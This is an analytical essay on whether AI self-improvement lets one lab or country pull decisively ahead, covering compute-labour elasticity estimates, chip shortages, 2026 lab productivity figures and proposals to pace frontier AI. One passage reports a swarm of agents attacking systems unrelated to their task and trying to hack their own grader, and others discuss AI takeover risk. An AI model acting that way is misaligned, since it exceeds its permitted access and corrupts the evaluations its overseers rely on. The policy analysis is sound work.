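One such point might come when AI can break into any computer system unless the other side has an equally good defence. Another might come when AI undermines nuclear deterrence. In the January essay, Amodei suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches.

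Thresholds can make gradual progress produce sudden changes in power. A country that is six months ahead reaches each threshold six months before its rival, even if both countries' AI improves gradually. Six months may be plenty of time for a cyberattack, but it is probably not enough to build a new fleet of submarines.

Amodei did not argue that the leading country should use this time to take control, and he said the other side would always be catching up. As in 2025, he wanted democracies to negotiate the rules for powerful AI from a stronger position. He also worried about two nearly equal powers, because each might think it had a 90% chance of winning a war.

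Patel was sceptical of critical moments because he had once assumed there would be one. In their interview three years earlier, he had kept asking about a decisive point two or three years away, but AI had instead kept improving and spreading. Amodei replied that he did not know whether there would be one critical moment, a few, or a longer window. That uncertainty makes his claim hard to test. His cyber example is the most useful, since researchers can at least measure how well a model attacks and defends real software.

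### Whether firms and states are different enough

The same lead can matter more between states than between firms because states can use force. A company with the best model for six months may win customers, but its competitors still have their staff, their chips and the protection of the courts, and the customers can come back. A government might use those six months to disable an opponent's defences, and no higher authority could reliably stop it. Near-equality lowers prices when the rivals are firms, but it might tempt governments into a war.

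Governments can also make the gap between countries larger than the gap between firms. American labs can all try to buy advanced chips, but export controls restrict China's access to them, and Amodei thought China was several years behind in making its own in quantity.

American labs do not have equal access to compute, though. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks* says Anthropic reportedly plans for ten gigawatts or more over the next few years, while OpenAI announced in 2025 alone partnerships for over 30 gigawatts. If all of that were built, and if returns to compute are log-linear, OpenAI's advantage would be at most about half a step.

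These are good reasons for Amodei to worry more about China than about OpenAI. But they concern the size of a lead and what its owner can do with it, while his claim about a runaway advantage concerns how a lead grows. That growth would happen inside companies. When one generation of Claude designs the next, Anthropic pulls ahead of OpenAI and Google as well as China, and America's lead is the lead of its best lab. If this loop is strong enough to put China out of reach, it might also put the second American lab out of reach, even though that lab starts closer.

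Firms might still stay close if staff moved between them, if they could rent each other's models, or if the government limited how far one could pull ahead. Amodei's essay proposes a common legal framework to handle the race between companies in democracies. A forecast of three or four firms would be much easier to defend if it assumed such a framework, but in the interview he relied on entry costs and the comparison with cloud computing.

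The courts may also offer less protection than they seem to. Amodei writes that his imagined country of geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and he names a "rogue corporate actor" as one of its possible owners. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance could control such a company. If he is right, a large enough commercial lead could give a company power much closer to a state's.

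Amodei's account therefore works well for early 2026, when a 20% speed-up left plenty of room for competitors. It works less well for the period after AI can build its successors, when he expected both a possible runaway advantage and a market of several firms. He still treated countries differently in November 2026, when he described "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI but insisted that authoritarian states must not build it first (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

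## Research on whether scarce compute slows progress, and whether it closes the lead

Amodei's estimates for early 2026 don't show how much faster a lab could progress once AI does most of the thinking. That depends partly on compute, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. If chips are scarce enough, even a lab with brilliant AI might improve its models only a few times faster than before. But a shortage slows the leader as well as its rivals, so it does not by itself explain why a lead would last.

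### Why AI research needs so many chips

Researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method will work without testing it. They try it on small models first and then on larger ones, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at full size. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research.

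Two much smaller Chinese developers divided their budgets similarly. MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million on final runs, and Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million. The totals come from the companies' stock market filings, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs using guesses about chip prices and efficiency. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without one family of models whose cost is especially uncertain.

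Labs could save some of this compute through better thinking, such as choosing experiments more carefully or stopping hopeless ones early, but researchers disagree about how much they could save.

### Unlimited thinking on a fixed stock of chips

Economists often use this formula for two inputs that work together:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour (human or AI) and a is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of compute limits the pace of progress, however much labour a lab adds.

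Let a = 0.5, and let K and L both start at 1, so that today's pace is also 1. As L grows without limit and K stays at 1, the pace approaches a cap of 0.5^(1/ρ). At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the cap is 2 times today's pace. At an elasticity of 0.83, ρ is −0.2 and the cap is 32 times.

| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
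|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No cap |

A lab that measured its progress after a tenfold increase in AI labour would struggle to tell an elasticity of 0.83 from one of 1. Early speed-ups are therefore a poor guide to whether a shortage of chips will eventually stop the acceleration.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing. It argued that with a value that low, any acceleration driven by software alone would end quickly. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from across the economy imply caps on progress ranging from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

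The cap also depends on *a*. If a lab divides its budget efficiently, *a* is roughly the share of research spending that goes to compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that this share is about two thirds. Raising *a* from a half to two thirds lowers the cap from 32 to 7.6 at an elasticity of 0.83.

### What the labs' past spending suggests

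Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If chips can easily replace people, labs should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this by measuring how compute per employee changed with the ratio of wages to chip prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If labs choose the cheapest mix of chips and people, this gives the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

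The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This means that when wages rose 1% relative to chip prices, compute per employee rose about 2.6%. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop AI from accelerating research.

The result reverses if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Chips got cheaper, but the largest training runs grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. Allowing for this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises. Better algorithms would not help either, because they make experiments and the largest training runs cheaper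 in the same proportion.

The data behind both estimates are thin. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no historical data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year spent a third as much on it as on training. They took this ratio from a report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, Denain and Wu found that final training runs cost only about a ninth as much as the rest of research compute. The definitions probably differ, and a constant error would not affect the elasticity. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, especially the one near zero.

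Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results. However, when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is slightly below the threshold of 1, although the difference is not statistically significant. The study is a useful first attempt, but the elasticity could still be almost anywhere between zero and well above 1.

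### Arguments that chips matter less than machines in a factory

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figures understate how far thinking can replace chips. AI researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, which has no real equivalent in a washing machine factory. The figures also measure what happens when a firm hires more workers, not what happens when its workers become smarter. In a survey by the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a lab's best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times.

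Davidson's best argument is about large experiments. Over the previous ten years, the biggest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and he argues that it did not. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, because extra researchers could not then have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, since the labs were also hiring quickly.

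Forethought's Davidson guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1. He bases this range mainly on which caps he finds believable for the speed-up from unlimited superintelligent labour. After talking to AI researchers, he finds a cap below tenfold implausible and has some doubts about any cap below thirtyfold. His estimate is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

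Davidson also put a 10–40% chance on better software alone raising effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

### Whether new discoveries get harder too quickly

Even with plenty of chips, automated research accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill, who used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Ho and Whitfill's 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but their intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38 respectively.

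Papers are a crude measure, partly because ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second approach, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96.

None of these values allows for a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu work out what difference that makes.

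| Elasticity between compute and labour | When software progress keeps accelerating on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's share of research spending is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Only if discoveries get easier as software improves |

Ho and Whitfill find that all their central estimates fall below 1 when the elasticity is exactly 1 and labour's share is about a third. The effect on timing is large. In an illustration by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, so four doublings take about a year. If labour counts for only a third as much, each doubling takes about 46% longer than the last, and four take nearly three years. Both calculations ignore any initial jump from putting millions of AI researchers to work.

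Daniel Eth and Davidson reached a more optimistic conclusion in a 2025 report, which also assumed an elasticity of 1. Davidson wrote soon afterwards that this value was probably slightly too high, but that without a hard compute bottleneck the returns were "comfortably good enough" for a software explosion. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) built on that report with a more detailed model. Both studies draw heavily on the same set of 2024 estimates, so they provide less evidence than two independent measurements would.

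More efficient software might get around the cap even when the elasticity is below 1. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of a given size on the same chips, so neither input is really fixed. This works only if experiments do not have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments in some cases but not reliably in all.

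### Algorithms that need more chips to work

Some improvements in software may depend on having more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues on the first and largest stage of training. In that research, algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times as efficient at the frontier. Over five years, these rates would make algorithms about 8 times as efficient at small scale and 98 times as efficient at the frontier.

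Researchers usually assume that capability depends on C = A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme alternative, C = min(A, T) × T, in which algorithmic improvements help only until A reaches T. Suppose a lab has T = 10 and raises A from 10 to 1,000. C rises from 100 to 10,000 in the usual model, but in the alternative it stays at 100 until the lab gets more chips.

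The truth is probably somewhere in between. If past gains in software depended even partly on growing compute, estimates of r from those years are too high for a lab whose compute is fixed. An AI researcher could then make excellent discoveries that its lab could not yet use.

### A rough test of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether AI already improves itself fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiplied three quantities: the return to research effort, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

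They put the return to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and estimate the effect of better algorithms on it at 6.5. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

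The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude gave Anthropic's engineers almost no benefit in early 2025, but in spring 2026 they reported that it made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points over that period, up to Opus 4.8, so the reported gain averages 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineering is only part of research.

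Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is plausible but sensitive to the estimates used. If productivity tripled over the last eight points alone, the recent rate would be about 15% per point, close to the threshold. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would cut the threshold to about 7% if the assumed growth in research inputs stayed the same.

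Other recent models do not address this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, covers how AI labour replaces human labour, but not whether experiments or training runs slow research. Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

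### Two labs facing the same shortage

Suppose the leader's AI does 1,000 times as much research labour as its staff do today, and the follower's AI does 100 times as much. With a = 0.5, the formula gives the leader's pace relative to the follower's.

| Elasticity | Both labs have the same chips | The leader has twice the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 2.0 |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

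At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times as much AI labour makes the leader only 1% faster, because chips limit both labs' progress. Doubling the leader's chips doubles its pace.

To see how the gap changes over time, suppose that both labs are at the cap and that fixed research effort adds the same amount of software efficiency each month. This is roughly what the average estimates in Chan and colleagues imply for constant effort. The leader starts at 4 and the follower at 2.

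| | Start: leader, follower | After 8 months: leader, follower | Ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chips (each adds 1 a month) | 4, 2 | 12, 10 | Falls from 2 to 1.2 | Stays at 2 months |
| Leader has twice the chips (adds 2 a month) | 4, 2 | 20, 10 | Stays at 2 | Grows from 2 to 10 months |

If the leader and the follower have equal chips, the follower catches up in relative terms without copying anything. If the leader has twice as many chips as the follower, it keeps its relative advantage and its time lead lengthens, even though its growth slows from 50% a month to 10%. This lead lasts but does not compound, because it doesn't depend on the leader's AI being better at research.

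If capability depends on scale, a chip advantage matters even more. In the extreme model, where C cannot exceed T², a lab with twice the chips can reach four times the capability.

Copying has the opposite effect, because a follower that learns what worked can skip many of the failed experiments. Denain and Wu say it might match a frontier model for a fraction of the original cost. If final training is only a tenth of research compute, a follower with half the leader's chips could have more than enough to catch up. MiniMax's relatively high spending on final runs fits this pattern, as does Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's spending does not fit it, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

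The top American labs differ in compute by less than a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures each developer's compute in units of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Estimated compute, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
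| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, yet by May 2026 journalists were describing OpenAI as trying to catch up. So an advantage of this size does not guarantee a lead. These totals include the compute used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's in 2025, so a lab with less compute overall could still use more for research.

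### From revenue to more chips

An advantage in chips can grow through sales. A company with a better model earns more money, buys more chips with it, and uses them to help produce a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop is already at work in individual companies, though they expect it to be slower than the loop through software.

Whether the loop widens a gap depends on how much revenue rises with capability. Assume, as Altman and Amodei do, that ten times the compute adds one step of capability, and that each lab spends the same fixed share of its revenue on chips. If each step multiplies revenue by ten, a lab with twice its rival's chips earns twice as much and can again buy twice as many chips. If each step multiplies revenue by only five, the twofold advantage shrinks to 1.6 after one round and 1.4 after two. If each step multiplies revenue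 by 20, the advantage grows to 2.5 and then 3.2.

Revenue could easily respond this strongly for a single company, because customers can switch to the better model. The effect is weaker if products have different strengths, as Amodei thinks they do. The labs also currently fund most of their spending with investors' money, so a lab that investors expect to win can buy chips before it earns the revenue to pay for them, and a lab with strong sales but doubtful prospects might struggle to keep up.

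The loop also depends on making and powering chips. *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, a June 2026 article in Tom's Hardware, reported that two major suppliers of the fast memory used in AI chips had sold out for the year. It also reported waits of three to five years for high-power transformers and three to seven years for new grid connections. An analysis it cites forecast that 30% to 50% of the large data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Local opposition adds to the delays, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled in the first three months of the year.

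An individual lab's compute can still grow faster than the total supply for a while. OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, compared with about elevenfold for the world at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably did not go to frontier developers, so they could still take a larger share. Once they can't, they can keep growing this fast only if the whole industry builds faster. Industry investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. Financial limits can stop an individual lab sooner, which is why Amodei would not order $1 trillion of compute a year.

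These limits slow the loop but do not necessarily close the gap. When nobody can get new chips quickly, each lab's share of compute depends mostly on what it ordered years earlier. A shortage therefore tends to preserve the labs' relative positions when it starts, whether they are level or one is ahead. Renting can change the shares faster. For example, SpaceX has started to rent some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which lets a lab with strong sales use a rival developer's chips.

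When a lead depends on hardware, other companies also have leverage over the leader. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power in one company or country. If progress also requires AI to improve chips and the factories that make them, they expect power to be spread across many countries and industries.

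### When a shortage allows both a lasting lead and gradual change

Scarce compute can keep progress slow even when AI is very capable. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is 0.5, a lab could have unlimited superintelligent researchers and still only double its pace. Nobody has shown that the elasticity is that low, but the evidence does not rule it out.

A chip shortage does much less to explain how progress could be slow while a lead compounds. Suppose two labs have the same chips and no access to each other's methods, and each lab's growth rate depends only on how good its software is. The leader grows faster than the follower only if better software raises the growth rate. But then each lab's progress also accelerates as its own software improves. If a chip shortage prevents that acceleration, it also prevents the leader's better AI from widening the gap.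 A smooth acceleration could still produce both a compounding lead and gradual progress, but the shortage would not be the reason they are compatible.

A lead can last in a slow-moving field if the leader has more chips, its rivals cannot buy or rent enough to catch up, and its methods do not leak faster than it finds new ones. The scenario in Amodei's case for export controls comes closest to meeting these conditions, since the controls are meant to keep millions of chips out of China. American labs are much further from meeting them. The largest have broadly similar amounts of compute and can rent more from some of the same companies, so a shortage severe enough to make progress gradual would probably also keep them close together.

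## June to December 2026: labs report faster research and ask for a slower pace

Formal models cannot determine how much AI speeds up research without measurements from inside a lab. Anthropic published such measurements in June 2026, and OpenAI did so in September. Over the same months, leaders of both companies began to ask for slower progress.

### What the labs counted

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

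In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

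In a test closer to research itself, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

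Anthropic also tested research judgment, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The best model in November 2025 had scored 51% on the first set, so models are clearly improving, but these results are not evidence that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff.

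The September figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measure how much researchers use AI agents. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight human hours. The figure doesn't measure finished research, since an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full workday.

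OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a lot of supervision. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failing 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

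Using agents this heavily is expensive. The top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to new models and large budgets for running them could keep adding to a lab's lead. A rich rival can match the budget, but it can't use another lab's model before that lab releases it.

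### From more work to faster progress

None of these figures measures a research speed-up. In a note on measuring AI research, METR (2026) distinguishes the inputs to research, such as code, experiments and agent hours, from its output, which is more capable AI. Human researchers and additional chips also contribute to that output, so an analyst has to estimate their share before crediting the rest to AI. The evidence also arrives late, because a gain in capability can't be measured until a lab has trained the model that shows it.

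OpenAI similarly said it does not expect overall progress to keep up with its own numbers, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown. The company expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

To measure Anthropic's rate of progress, METR staff studied internal data and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thinks AI probably caused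 most of the acceleration. In February, Amodei had put the research speed-up at 15% to 20%.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help other developers move faster. It evidently believes that its rivals do not yet know everything it has learned and would catch up faster if they did.

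*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling overall AI progress requires a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If half of AI progress normally comes from better software and half from more training compute, and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need experiments to improve software. If labour and experiments matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, improving software three times as fast with the same chips takes nine times the labour.

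The same assumptions give the following figures for other speed-ups.

| Overall AI progress | Software progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

If Anthropic's researchers produced four times as much in March, overall progress would have been about 1.5 times as fast. Amodei's February estimate implies that labour only doubled. Staff may have overestimated their gains, as Anthropic suspects, or Mythos Preview may have helped more than the models Amodei had in mind.

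Cotra raises the estimate of the labour needed for a doubling to about ten times as much, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models. The two figures are surprisingly close, but both are rough, and METR's range is consistent with a labour gain of anywhere from 2.6 to 25 times.

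METR's best estimate is also evidence against scarce chips tightly limiting research, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out such a limit. An elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights, would cap software progress at double its old pace. The best estimate implies a threefold gain, which would rule out that cap unless Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments had also started growing faster. The bottom of METR's range implies a gain of only 1.6 times, which is below the cap.

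### Compute in Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's June report describes three possible futures, and compute has a different role in each. In one, progress stalls, which could happen because scaling never gives models the judgment of a great researcher, or because the world lacks the chips, electricity or network capacity for the next step. Anthropic includes this scenario for completeness but thinks it unlikely, because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off. Even if progress stalled, it would expect large changes, because most of the economy has barely begun to use existing models.

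Anthropic thinks it more likely that AI will do most of the development while people set directions and judge results. Running an experiment would then take almost no human time but would still use compute. People would become the bottleneck in other ways. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, and the company suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill. If so, a better-managed lab could pull ahead of one with equally good AI.

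In the remaining scenario, AI builds its successors by itself. Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on how much compute is available, "or the speed of discovering various efficiencies" in training and running AI. If progress depends on the supply of chips, two labs with equal supplies move equally fast and neither pulls away. But if it depends on finding better algorithms, the lab with the better AI may find them sooner and increase its lead.

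Anthropic does not describe a runaway company in any of the three scenarios, and it discusses leads only in connection with pauses. It writes that one lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but achieve much less than a joint pause, and that whoever kept going "could inherit the lead". In both remarks, Anthropic assumes that rivals are close enough to take the lead fairly soon.

Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

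### Pachocki on racing and slowing down

OpenAI's chief scientist addressed the same problem in September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". OpenAI decided around 2017 that progress comes mainly from more compute, and sought far more than it had planned to use. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling compute, because important ones tend to come with access to it. In his account, recursive self-improvement (RSI) continues the pattern, as AI takes over more of the research and also improves the hardware.

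He writes that OpenAI is steering its research towards RSI because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", but stresses that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right collective choice. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

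These views are consistent if the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would prefer that nobody raced. Belief in a compounding lead makes this dilemma worse. A lab that slows down alone in an ordinary market loses some customers, but in a self-reinforcing race it might never catch up. The more strongly Pachocki believes that RSI is the only way to keep up, the less he should expect anyone to slow down voluntarily. He seems to recognise this, since he also wants mandatory safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

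Pachocki also says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that powerful AI may be necessary to defend against other people's dangerous AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers break into them. This argument is about relative position, because defenders have to stay roughly level with attackers however fast both are moving.

Pachocki restates the aims for OpenAI that he and Altman set out in a joint post in June. OpenAI would build an automated researcher while finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". It would also deliver the scientific and economic benefits of AI and give everyone a personal AGI. The last aim would distribute AI widely, but a single company could achieve it, as it could Altman's wish in *The Gentle Singularity*.

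Keeping people involved in the research would slow it down. If people still did 5% of the original work at their old speed, Amdahl's law would limit the lab to 20 times its former pace. A competitor that removed them would not have this limit, so labs in a race would find it hard to keep people involved unless every lab accepted the same restriction. OpenAI had also not clearly ruled out removing people from the research, since on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, the company described "aligned, full RSI" as something it did not yet know how to reach safely.

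### Amodei's plan for pacing

By then, many people in the industry were discussing pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Amodei adapted the letter's title for his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

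Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

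He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier lab, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought pausing had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He now hoped for "an extra year or two" to study models before they reached critical levels of capability.

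The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the call on the day it appeared, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. Two days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed slowing down. In July, Hassabis had already proposed a standards body to test frontier models from across the industry, as Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. Tests would slow a lab only if somebody could make it wait for the results. But the proposal makes sense whether or not a slight lead can become a chasm, a question Hassabis had left open in 2025.

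In November, Amodei turned his plan into five principles for legislation. He proposed risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, general powers to pace AI, and a speed limit on RSI. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly better model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially.

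Anthropic promised that if a model advances the frontier, it would not use that model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft.

### What pacing would do to leads

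Amodei claimed in September that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This is plausible for companies that all slow down together. If the leader is three months ahead and everyone moves at half speed, the capability gap stays the same, but the follower needs six months instead of three to reach the leader's current level.

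The lead over China is harder to protect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the November essay in which Amodei writes that American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American labs moved at half speed and Chinese labs did not slow down, America would lose six months of its lead every year. Gaining an extra year to prepare would take two years at half speed and use up 12 months of the lead, which is all of it even by Amodei's higher figure.

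Tighter export controls, which Amodei wants, might slow China too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, that compute would increasingly make progress faster. On this view, America could give up some of its current lead and regain it later, as long as it kept its advantage in chips and China did not find a way around the controls.

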